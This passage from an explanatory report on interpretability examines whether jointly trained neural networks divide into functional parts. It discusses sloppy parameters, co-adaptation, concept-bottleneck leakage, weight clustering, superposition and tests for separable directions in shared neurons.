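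This matters for the common practice of comparing networks, with each other or with brains, by how similar their internal activity is on different pairs of inputs. Theiss and colleagues prove that in a sufficiently wide ReLU network, and with few enough test inputs, one can rearrange the weights without changing the function so that this pattern of similarities correlates almost perfectly, positively or negatively, with any chosen reference pattern. The proof does not show that training finds such weights. They also show that, under certain conditions, choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares eliminates the zero groups and leaves one pattern of similarities, in which each feature counts according to its contribution to the output.

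Even a unique solution may not be the intended one. If the programmer of the two-module example adds a tiny penalty on a² + b², training ends just below a = 4 and b = 4 from any starting point, which leaves A about 1 too high and B about 1 too low.

### Good predictions from loosely determined parameters

An exact symmetry has an eigenvalue of zero. In practice, many more directions have small nonzero eigenvalues, like the 0.01 in the example with correlated inputs. Researchers call a model *sloppy* if its eigenvalues spread roughly evenly over many powers of ten. The data then determine a few "stiff" combinations of parameters precisely and the remaining "sloppy" ones hardly at all.

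The idea comes from biology. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division, daily rhythms and metabolism, each with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. All 17 were sloppy. In all but one, the eigenvalues spanned a factor of more than a million, so a parameter change in the loosest direction had to be over a thousand times as large as one in the tightest to have the same effect on the model's behaviour. No clear gap separated the parameter combinations that mattered from those that did not, and few directions lined up with any single parameter.

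One of the models, which describes how cells respond to growth factors, has 48 parameters that its developers had fitted together to 68 data points from 14 experiments. After the fit, the uncertainty range of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50, yet the model gave tight predictions of how the cells would respond to interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. Gutenkunst and colleagues then calculated how precise the predictions would be if experimenters measured the parameters individually instead. For one prediction that involves 24 of the parameters, experimenters would have to measure all 24 to within about 25 percent to match the precision of the fit. If they left one unmeasured, with only a rough estimate spanning a factor of a thousand, the prediction would probably be useless, even though every parameter would be better known than it was after the fit.

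The two-module example explains this odd result. Fitting the total allows a and b to vary widely, but only together, so that their errors always cancel. Separate measurements of a and b, each accurate to within 1, can give a total that is wrong by 2, because independent measurement errors need not cancel.

A successful prediction is therefore weak evidence about any one parameter. Gutenkunst and colleagues add that a model may predict well even if its structure is wrong, for example when one simulated pathway with adjusted parameters reproduces the effects of two real ones. They recommend that modellers focus on predictions rather than parameter values.

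According to White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, experiments designed to determine a model's parameters can make details matter that the model leaves out, and the model then no longer fits the data. Collecting more data may therefore not settle what a parameter "really" is, because in an approximate model the parameter may have been standing in for something the model omits.

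Deep networks show a similar pattern. Bauer and colleagues trained ResNet20, an image classifier with 20 layers and about 270,000 parameters, until it made no errors on its training images, which belong to ten classes. They found only a handful of stiff directions, in line with earlier work that counted one for each class. The remaining eigenvalues formed a long tail with no visible lower limit. This tail grew during training as moderate eigenvalues became rarer, so having many parameters does not fully explain it. When the researchers randomly shuffled the labels, the network still learned them perfectly, but moderate and large eigenvalues became more common during training.

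*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) attributes the pattern largely to the data. In natural images, text and sound, a few combinations of input values account for most of the variation, which resembles the case of ρ close to 1 on a larger scale. The paper also reproduces an earlier finding that networks with different architectures and between 0.6 and 50 million weights make predictions that follow closely related paths during training. Fifty dimensions captured 98 percent of the structure of the distances between these predictions.

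Mao and colleagues analyse linear models and related methods mathematically, and extend the analysis to deep networks by analogy. Correlated inputs cannot fully explain the ResNet20 spectrum, because shuffling the labels changed the spectrum without changing the images. The two findings are still consistent with each other. Training constrains a network's predictions far more than its weights, so different networks can behave alike even though no single weight has a well-determined value.

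### Co-adaptation

Gradient training couples the gradients in every network, and it can also lead to *co-adaptation*, in which parts trained together come to rely on each other's particular quirks. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) describes the extreme case, in which a neuron that detects some feature "is only helpful in the context of several other specific feature detectors".

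Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) explain that training computes the slope for each parameter with the other units as they are, so a unit may change in a way that corrects the other units' mistakes, just as b settled at 2 to offset an a of 6. To illustrate this, they compared two networks of 256 hidden neurons that learned to reproduce images of handwritten digits. In the ordinary network, single neurons did not seem to detect anything meaningful. In the other, which they trained with dropout (a method that switches off random neurons during training), many neurons seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots. Both networks reproduced new images about equally well, so their overall error did not reveal this difference. The researchers judged by eye what the neurons detected, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive.

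*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski et al., 2014) reports a stronger test. The researchers trained an eight-layer network to sort photographs into 500 classes. They then froze its first few layers, reset the later layers to random weights, and retrained those later layers on the same task. Good weights for the later layers existed, because the original network had them. Retraining recovered the original accuracy when only the first one or two layers were kept, but not when the first four or five were. Keeping six or seven brought accuracy almost back to normal, apparently because the one or two remaining layers were easy to learn. When all the layers could change during retraining, no accuracy was lost.

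Yosinski and colleagues concluded that the middle layers contained "fragile co-adapted features", which training had found only by adjusting those layers jointly. In the two-module example, retraining B with A frozen at 6 always brings b back to 2, but in a deep network, layers that match the frozen ones may exist and still be hard to find. The result is evidence that retraining is difficult, but it leaves open whether the frozen layers carry usable information. The first two layers also worked almost perfectly in a network for 500 different classes, so some layers depended much less than others on the layers they were originally trained with.

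### Whether coupled parameters mean coupled functions

One could object that claims about components usually concern functions rather than parameters, and that dependence between parameters does not imply dependence between functions. A coupled system may still separate in another basis, as the two-module system does. With s = a + b and d = a − b, the loss becomes (s − 8)²/2, which removes the coupling, so one can adjust s without considering d. Near an optimum, such a change of basis is always possible to a good approximation, because every Hessian has a full set of independent directions. If coupled parameters ruled out modularity, no jointly trained system could be modular, which is too strong a conclusion.

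Zeroing a single neuron in network B damaged both answers, but the network's two functions can be separated in the same way. With the inputs 5 and 3, an experimenter can subtract the average of the two activities, 4, from each first-layer neuron, leaving 1 and −1. The second layer then returns 0 and 2, so the sum is lost and the difference is intact. If the experimenter instead subtracts half the difference, 1, from the first neuron and adds it to the second, the activities become 4 and 4, and the network returns 8 and 0. The two functions correspond to directions in the layer's activity rather than to individual neurons.

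The objection is correct, but it does not restore every claim about parts. In the two-module system, the independent quantities are the sum and the difference, neither of which belongs to A or B alone, so the new basis does not help determine whether A is correct. The independent directions of a Hessian also need not mean anything. Gutenkunst and colleagues found that even the stiffest ones often mixed many parameters and gave little guidance for simplifying a model. Nor does a loose direction in the weights mean that some part is dispensable. Bauer and colleagues mention a genetic network in fly embryos that is sloppy in this sense, yet cannot maintain its performance if a gene is removed, even after everything else is readjusted.

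Nonlinear functions also restrict the choice of basis. A series of linear layers permits any invertible change of basis, but rotating the neurons' activity in a ReLU layer generally changes what the network computes. Whether a particular trained network separates into directions therefore cannot be determined from the form of the gradient. Researchers have to look for separable subspaces in trained networks and test them by intervening. Even when a separation succeeds, alternatives may explain the behaviour equally well.

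## What happens to designed modules trained together

The designers of some neural networks divide a task into steps, assign each step to a named part, and then train all the parts together on the final answer. Sun and Guyon illustrate the appeal of this division with a factory. If the raw material is bad, the factory has to change its purchasing, but it can leave forging and assembly alone. Tracing a failure to one stage in this way works only if each part does the job it is named for, so researchers have compared the parts' outputs with what people think those outputs should be.

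### Programs made of find, filter and count

A *neural module network* answers a question by turning it into a short program and running it. One component, the parser, writes the program. Small trained networks, which the designers call modules, then carry out its operations. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

Here *find* should pick out every dog in the picture and *filter* should keep only the black ones. *Count* then counts each group, and *equal* compares the two numbers.

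Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether such modules do what their names suggest. In one task, the network has to decide whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs. An object detector first draws boxes around things in the photographs, and *find* and *filter* then give each box a probability of belonging to their output. The researchers supplied the correct programs, so the parser could not cause errors. In the basic version, they trained the modules only on whether the final answer was right.

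For 536 examples, experts drew the boxes that each module should have selected. A module's selection counted as correct if its probability was above 0.5 and its box overlapped enough with one of the experts' boxes. The researchers calculated an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of selected boxes that were correct with the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. The highest possible average was 0.89, because the detector did not propose a suitable box for every object.

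The version with the most accurate answers scored only 0.11. It answered 71.2 percent of the examples correctly, almost as many as a comparable network without modules (71.7 percent). In one example, one of two dogs was not black. The network correctly rejected the sentence, but *find* had missed one of the dogs because it was already doing part of *filter*'s work.

Much of the trouble came from *count*, which in this version was a flexible network that received the visual features of the boxes as well as their probabilities. Training could therefore make *count* do some of the finding and filtering itself, which left little pressure on the other two modules to do it. When the researchers replaced this network with a module that adds up the probabilities, the match with the experts rose to 0.28, but accuracy fell to 68.4 percent. Simple addition counts an object twice if two boxes cover it,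 and it counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5 percent each as one object. A third version, which has fewer than 300 parameters and learns to discount overlapping and doubtful boxes, reached 69.6 percent accuracy with the same match of 0.28.

The researchers also changed the modules' text input. Language networks mix information from the whole sentence into their representation of each word, so the representation of "car" in "red car" may already include the colour, leaving *filter* with nothing to do. In one example, *find* selected none of the llamas in a photograph, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and the module was selecting only llamas that were eating. When the researchers blanked out the other words, it selected the right boxes. They also trained *find* and *filter* beforehand on a different dataset with known correct boxes. With both changes and the small *count*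 module, the match rose to 0.47 and accuracy was 68.7 percent. The modules came much closer to their intended jobs while accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points, but the match was still far below the possible 0.89. Scores varied greatly between objects, from 0.71 for finding dogs to 0.05 for safety pins.

Supervising the modules did not reduce answer quality in a second task, answering questions about written passages. The researchers measured how little probability the modules placed on the correct words, so lower scores are better. When they added training targets for the modules that find numbers and dates, the score improved from 11.2 to 6.5, and answer quality rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

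What each module learns also depends on which other modules are available. To find the longest touchdown in a report of a football game, the *find* module should find all the touchdowns and another module should pick the longest. If the designers leave out the second module, *find* has to return the longest touchdown by itself. A network without modules for sorting and comparing scored 8.4, worse than the supervised network's 6.5.

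More faithful modules did not always perform better on new kinds of question. With photographs, the least faithful network tended to do best on unfamiliar combinations of operations. But with text, supervising the modules raised performance from 32.3 to 78.3 when the researchers trained on questions about maximum values and "greater than", then tested on minimum values and "less than".

### Named concepts between input and label

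A *concept bottleneck model* has two stages. The first, g, maps an input x to scores for concepts that people have chosen, and the second, f, maps those scores to a label. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays using ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 species of birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Both datasets include the true value of each concept for every training example.

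Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two stages:

- In *independent* training, g learns to predict the concepts and f learns to predict the label from the true concepts. The developer then connects them.
- In *sequential* training, the developer trains g first, freezes it, and trains f on the scores that g produces.
- In *joint* training, both stages change at once to minimize a single loss.

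For one example with the true label y and true concepts c₁, c₂ and so on, the joint loss is

L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_Cⱼ(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term measures the error in the label, and the second adds up the errors in the concepts. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training on the final answer, while a very large λ approaches sequential training. Only joint training lets errors in the label change g, so a concept score may move away from the true concept if that lowers the label error by more than it raises the weighted concept error.

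To see whether f used the concepts as intended, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with true ones, as a radiologist might when correcting the model. On the X-rays, replacing two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3, on a grade scale of 0 to 3. When they replaced all ten, the independently trained model did best, which makes sense because its second stage had learned from true concepts. But in a joint model with λ = 0.01, the true concepts made the predictions slightly worse. Its second stage had adapted to the first stage's version of the concepts, much as the errors compensated for each other in the two-module example.

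### Leakage

*Leakage* means that a concept score carries information that the true concept does not, usually about the label. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) demonstrated it by training models with just one concept each. The jointly trained models predicted the label far better than a predictor given the concept's true value, so their scores must have carried extra information. The independently and sequentially trained models did about as well as that predictor.

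Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that training modules separately does not always keep unintended information out of their outputs. They trained a first stage to recognize two concepts in images of handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five", using images that contained neither fours nor fives. They then froze it and trained a second stage to tell odd digits from even ones. The correct concept labels cannot help with this task, because both are false for every image. Accuracy should therefore have been 50 percent, but it was 69 percent. The first stage returns a probability for each concept rather than a plain yes or no. The probability for "is a four" depends on how close an image lies to the boundary between fours and other digits, so it carries information about the image's general shape that the second stage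 can use.

Joint training can pass on much more. Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts, with the label "yes" if at least two were true. They gave the model only two of the concepts. Those two determine the label when they agree, but when they differ, the label depends on the missing third concept.

Performance is measured by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. In a quarter of such pairs, the two known concepts have different values from each other in both cases, so a predictor given only these concepts can do no better than chance on those pairs. Its AUC cannot exceed 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. A network given the true values of the two concepts reached exactly 0.875, while the joint model reached 0.999. Each of the joint model's two concept scores also predicted the missing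 concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn that concept.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) defines the leakage of a whole set of concept scores ĉ as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains when the true concepts c are known (first term) and when the scores are known as well (second term). In the three-concept example, the two known concepts determine the label half the time and otherwise leave it as uncertain as a coin toss, so H(y | c) is 0.5 bits. If the scores determine the label, the second term is zero and the leakage is 0.5 bits.

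Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a measure for single concepts:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

I(ĉᵢ; y) is the number of bits by which knowing the score of concept i reduces uncertainty about the label. The excess is this quantity minus the same quantity for the true concept. A second measure compares the information that pairs of concept scores give about each other with the information that pairs of true concepts give about each other.

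Parisini and colleagues showed why accuracy is not a sufficient check. They trained two joint models, with λ at 0.1 and 0.01, and both predicted every concept and label correctly on images of simple three-dimensional shapes. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the model with λ at 0.1 kept its full accuracy, while the one with λ at 0.01 lost 67 percentage points. Across eight datasets, the correlation between their measure of label leakage and the drop in accuracy from such replacements ranged from 0.49, on photographs of skin lesions, to 0.84.

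In 14 of 15 comparisons, models leaked more when some of the relevant concepts were missing. Leakage also rose in seven of nine comparisons when the second stage was too simple to calculate the label from the concepts, which left the first stage to do part of the calculation. A larger λ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it.

A low leakage score does not prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both measures for four designs, each trained once. One design scored almost zero on both only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from the concepts.

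### What it costs to keep parts to their jobs

The accuracy of separately trained stages depends on the task. Koh and colleagues found the following errors on new examples. The X-ray columns give root-mean-square errors, and the bird columns give the share of wrong answers.

| Training | X-ray grade | X-ray concepts | Bird species | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
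| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary, without concepts | 0.441 | – | 17.5% | – |

Freezing the first stage did not make predictions worse on the X-rays, perhaps because radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points compared with joint training. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tested separation in a simulated kitchen where several programs learn to cook together by earning rewards. Blocking the reward signal from changing the concept stage gave about the same final reward as joint training.

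Independent training loses much more accuracy when important concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*) trained models on the bird photographs with only 22 attributes. An independently trained model identified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly. A joint model with 500 additional units with no assigned meaning identified 73.3 percent, and it recognized the 22 attributes almost as well as the independent model did.

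Such a model would normally be free to ignore its named concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a second label loss, which the training program calculates after replacing all the concept scores with the true values:

L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x) with the true concepts substituted), y)

With this term, correcting the model's concepts improved its predictions, and its second stage weighted the concepts much as the independently trained model did. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five most heavily weighted units for each species in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 2.0 without the term.

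Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign. If the available concepts cannot determine the label, a model without leakage must be inaccurate and its explanations incomplete. But the information about each concept must stay in a known place, where a person can change it without destroying the rest.

Parisini and colleagues illustrate the danger with a model that recommends cancer treatment based on concepts such as tumour grade. If the list of concepts omits metastases, training may hide information about them in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would also change what the model has recorded about metastases. Espinosa Zarlenga's definition of benign leakage excludes this case. Parisini and colleagues nevertheless recommend that developers who cannot obtain the missing concepts treat the task as unsuitable for this approach. *Foundations of Interpretable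 Models* (2025) takes the middle position that leakage about the label can be useful if developers control it well, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

Training with substituted concepts also makes substitution a weaker test. Parisini and colleagues studied models that represent each concept with two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and that receive some true concepts during training. In two of five datasets, the vector that the true concept would select carried more information about the label than the other vector. Substituting the true concept can then improve predictions partly because it selects the more informative vector.

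One of Espinosa Zarlenga's own experiments points to a similar gap. He trained an ordinary network with the substitution term, inserting true concepts at 22 chosen neurons but never training those neurons to recognize them. Correcting the neurons improved the predictions, but their own activity was a less reliable indicator of what was in the image. It detected the concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with about 0.94 for the models with concept training.

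The model with 500 extra units supports the claim that correcting a concept will usually improve the answer, but not that the answer depends only on the named concepts, which a doctor or auditor might assume from looking at them.

### Driving systems

The same choice arises in self-driving cars. Conventional driving software has separate stages that detect the road and other road users (perception), estimate how those users will move (prediction) and choose a path (planning). Engineers can test each stage at its interface with the next, for example by comparing detected pedestrians with labelled ones. End-to-end systems learn all three tasks jointly. According to Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, such systems achieve the best results on some driving benchmarks but lack the interfaces that allowed tests of single stages. When something goes wrong, engineers have to change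 the training data and retrain, guided mostly by guesswork.

Some jointly trained systems retain readable intermediate outputs. Motzkus and Bernhard mention one that produces separate representations of the drivable area, lane markings and road users. Adding training targets for mapping and collision prediction improved another system's planning. Engineers can compare such outputs with labelled scenes to find out whether the system detected a pedestrian. But experience with concept bottlenecks suggests that an accurate map does not guarantee that the planner relies on it. If the planner takes the map as its input, engineers can substitute a correct map and check whether the chosen path improves. If the map is only a side output of layers that the planner also uses, changing it does not affect the path.

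Motzkus and Bernhard try to recover meaningful parts after training. They train a *sparse autoencoder* on the internal activity from just before the system scores its candidate paths. This second network rewrites the activity as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. They interpret these directions partly by examining the driving scenes that activate them most strongly. When they suppressed directions associated with mistakes, the system got better at avoiding collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights.

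These experiments show that the directions affect the driving, which a correlation with certain scenes would not show. But the researchers named the directions only after training, so nobody had specified beforehand what each should do. Suppressing a direction may just offset a fault elsewhere, as a new cloud scheme may in a climate model.

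## How modular ordinary trained networks are

Designers don't assign functions to the parts of most networks, so researchers who want to know whether a network is modular have to look for a division that arose during training. The weights are the easiest place to start, because examining them requires neither data nor any idea of what the parts might do.

### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph. Each neuron is a point, and the strength of the link between two neurons is the absolute value of the weight that connects them. The researchers divided the neurons into k groups and calculated the *normalized cut*:

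n-cut = W(X₁, rest) / vol(X₁) + … + W(Xₖ, rest) / vol(Xₖ)

Here W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the links between group i and all other neurons. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the total link strengths of the neurons in the group. The n-cut divided by k is the average share of a group's link strength that goes to neurons outside it, so a lower n-cut means a more clusterable network.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, with a weight of 3 from each input to its matching output and 1 to the other output. If each input is grouped with its matching output, the links between the groups have a total weight of 2 and each group has a volume of 8, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. If all four weights were 2, the n-cut would be 1.

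Trying every division of a real network would take far too long, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, a standard algorithm that finds a good division but not necessarily the best one. A network with a few large weights and many small ones will form clusters to some extent wherever the large weights happen to be, so as a baseline they randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and clustered the result. If the trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, the difference must come from how its weights are arranged, since the weights themselves are the same.

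*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier paper from this project that the later work supersedes, compares networks trained on three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. After ordinary training, the researchers *pruned* them, gradually removing 90 percent of the weights while training continued. They trained ten networks in each condition, made 320 shuffled copies of each, and divided every network into four groups.

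| Images | Dropout | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Networks below all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | No | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| Digits | Yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | No | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Clothing | Yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Photographs | No | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| Photographs | Yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

Five of the ten photograph networks trained without dropout were less clusterable than all of their own shuffled versions. Training therefore sometimes spreads strong connections more evenly than chance would, instead of gathering them into groups.

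Even the clusterable networks were far from divided into separate parts. With four groups, an n-cut of 2.00 means that half of a typical group's link strength goes to other groups. In the best condition in the table, this share is 43 percent, compared with about 60 percent in untrained networks. The paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic".

### Dropout, pruning and learning

Dropout made the clusters sharper on all three sets of images, which surprised the researchers. With dropout, a neuron does better if it draws on many others than if it relies on a few that may be switched off, so one might expect the clusters to blur. The 2020 paper left open why dropout sharpened them.

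Pruning lowers the n-cut partly because any network with few connections is easier to divide. When Filan and colleagues divided the digit networks into twelve groups instead of four, pruning reduced their n-cut from 10.02 to 8.88, but the n-cut of their shuffled copies also fell, from 10.17 to 9.18. The trained networks' n-cut was 0.14 below that of their shuffled copies before pruning and 0.30 below it afterwards. In networks trained with dropout, this difference grew from 0.33 to 0.90.

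Other common practices had inconsistent effects. Some developers penalize the sum of the absolute weights during training, to keep most weights near zero. Pruned digit networks trained this way were less clusterable than their shuffles, with an n-cut of 10.06 compared with 2.72. The results also depended on the type of network. Small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters all over an image, were mostly no more clusterable than their shuffles, with or without pruning. A larger convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs was reliably more clusterable than its shuffles only with both dropout and pruning.

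Filan and colleagues also examined six well-known networks that other groups had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffles, but sometimes only slightly. For ResNet-50, the n-cut was 4.125, compared with an average of 4.185 for the shuffles.

The researchers found similar results with four, seven, ten and twelve groups, but not with two. When they divided 40 pruned networks trained on digit and clothing images into two groups, none divided more cleanly than all its shuffled versions. So these networks do not split into two halves, even if they contain smaller clusters.

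To test whether the clusters come from learning or just from many steps of gradient descent, the researchers trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks failed to learn the labels and were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With 3,000 images and longer training, all ten networks trained without dropout memorized every label and were more clusterable than their shuffles.

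Clusters therefore accompany learning. But random labels contain no sub-tasks to divide among parts of a network, so clusters can appear without any sensible division of labour. Filan and colleagues did find some evidence that suitable tasks encourage clusters. They trained networks to give the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side in one image, a task that lets a network process each half separately. All five unpruned networks were more clusterable than their shuffles, compared with two of five when both halves always showed the same digit. However, networks that learned both to read digits and to count lines had n-cuts between those of networks trained on either task alone, although separate regions for the two tasks should have made them more clusterable.

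### Whether the clusters have functions

The n-cut does not measure what the neurons compute. Network A from the start of this report computes the sum and the difference in its first layer, and network B computes them in its second, so the graph of one is the graph of the other read backwards. The links have no direction, so both networks have the same n-cut, even though the first-layer neurons have separate functions only in A.

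In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) silenced the neurons of one cluster within one layer and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from silencing each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. Clusters whose silencing did unusually great damage were more common than chance would predict. On average, silencing a cluster did more damage than silencing a random group in VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet, but slightly less in ResNet18.

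If a cluster specialized in recognizing dogs, silencing it should harm the recognition of dogs much more than that of other things. Hod and colleagues found that in every network, this gap between classes was smaller on average for clusters than for random groups. They had more success when they generated an image to excite a whole group of neurons at once. In most of the networks, a single image could excite a cluster more strongly than a random group, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster respond to related features. They recommend using clustering to choose groups for closer study, since it does not reveal what a group does.

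One can also cluster neurons by their behaviour instead of their weights, but the result depends on which behaviour one compares. *Clustering units in neural networks* tested two approaches on simple networks that classify digits. One counts two neurons as similar if they respond alike to changes in the input, the other if changes in their activity have similar effects on the output. Dropout again made the networks much more modular, while other ways of restraining the weights had modest effects. But the clusters from the two approaches had little in common. Neurons that detect the same thing need not contribute to the same result, so a claim that some neurons form a module is incomplete unless it specifies how similarity was measured.

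### Two sub-networks with few connections

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, set the structure of a network and measured the function of its parts. They built the network from two sub-networks of 100 neurons each, connected all the neurons within each sub-network, and varied the fraction p of possible connections between the two. Each sub-network received an image of a different digit. The network had to return one of the digits if both were even or both were odd, and the other digit if not. Each sub-network only has to recognize its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

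Béna and Goodman measured structural modularity with a standard score, Q, that compares the share of connections inside the groups with the share one would expect by chance. For this network it works out as

Q = ½ · (1 − p) / (1 + p)

so it runs from 0, when every neuron is connected to every other, to 0.5, when the halves are separate.

Measuring specialization is harder, because no sub-network was trained to report its own digit. In one of three methods, the researchers passed each sub-network's output through a bottleneck of five neurons and retrained only the last step to name one of the two digits. In another, they checked how similar a sub-network's activity remained when one digit stayed the same and the other changed.

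The third method uses a *weight mask*, which switches off some of a trained network's weights and leaves the rest unchanged. The training program gives every weight a score and keeps only the top-scoring 5 percent, adjusting the scores but never the weights until the remaining network does a chosen sub-task as well as possible. If the masks for two sub-tasks keep different weights, the sub-tasks can run on separate parts of the network. If the masks keep the same weights, the network may be reusing those weights for both sub-tasks. Béna and Goodman counted how many of the weights needed to recognize a digit were in the sub-network that received that digit.

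A mask shows that certain weights are sufficient for a sub-task, but other sets of weights might be too. The search for a mask can also create an ability instead of finding one, since researchers have found masks that make untrained, random networks perform well. Béna and Goodman checked that their masks worked substantially better on trained networks than on random ones.

With the first two methods, specialization began to rise only when p fell below 0.01, meaning fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction and a Q above 0.49. The masks showed some specialization earlier, but no substantial increase until Q reached about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, with about 18 percent of the possible connections present, the network would look clearly modular on a wiring diagram, but its halves showed little or no specialization.

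This makes the modest clusters in ordinary networks weak evidence of separate functions. Béna and Goodman studied only one small network and one task, so their thresholds may not apply elsewhere. But the task was easy to divide between the network's two halves, and they divided it only when very few connections joined them.

### Three features in two neurons

The candidate modules so far have been groups of neurons. One reason such groups may fail to separate functions is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons.

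Two neurons can represent three features, for example, if each feature has its own direction in the plane of their joint activity, 120 degrees from the others:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Text | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a feature, the next layer multiplies the two activities by the two numbers in that feature's row, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero. If the image contains only wheels, the test for wheels correctly gives 1 and the other two give 0. If it contains fur and wheels, the tests for those features each give only 0.5. If it contains all three features, their contributions cancel and every test gives 0. The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

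Neuron 1 helps represent all three features. Silencing it removes fur completely but also lowers the scores for wheels and text to 0.75. Silencing neuron 2 leaves fur intact but makes wheels and text indistinguishable. Using a different pair of directions would not give each feature its own dimension, because there are three features and only two dimensions.

However, superposition concerns single features, and a function such as recognizing grammar may involve many of them. Neurons can also be mixed without superposition. In the first layer of network B, two functions share two neurons but lie along separate directions, which a search limited to single neurons would miss.

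### Separate directions in shared neurons

In October 2026, Saha, Bergen and Khosla made this possibility into a series of tests in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They take the activity h of a layer with many neurons, apply a matrix Q to it, and divide the result into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

Block A should support one function, block B another, and the third block holds everything else. The tests differ in which matrices they allow.

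- A *permutation* only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- A *rotation* may mix neurons, but it keeps the new directions at right angles.
- An *invertible linear map* may also stretch and skew the activity, within a limit. Suppose that one neuron's activity is a + b and the other's is b, where a belongs to one function and b to the other. No rotation separates a from b, but subtracting the second activity from the first does.

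Each set of matrices includes the one before it, so the strictest test that a network passes shows how its functions are arranged.

To judge the result, Saha and colleagues looked for a *double dissociation*, in which removing block A impairs function A and spares function B, and removing block B does the reverse. They set one block to zero at every time step, mapped the activity back to the neurons, and let the network continue. They then calculated

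DDI = max(0, smaller intended loss − larger side effect)

where the intended loss is the drop in accuracy on the function that the removed block should support, and the side effect is the drop on the other function.

One network, for example, received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report whichever one a context signal indicated. Its accuracy was about 87 percent on each. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy on motion by 36.4 percentage points and on colour by 3.6. Removing the colour block reduced accuracy on colour by 31.4 points and on motion by 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, so the index could hardly have exceeded 0.37 in this task. Only the linear map separated the two functions, as permutations and rotations gave index values close to zero.

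The main experiment used *recurrent* networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step. Each had 256 neurons and learned eleven tasks modelled on psychology experiments. Saha and colleagues tried to separate two unrelated tasks, pointing away from a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They compared networks that use tanh with networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU.

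| How the blocks are chosen | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by how much their activity varies in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

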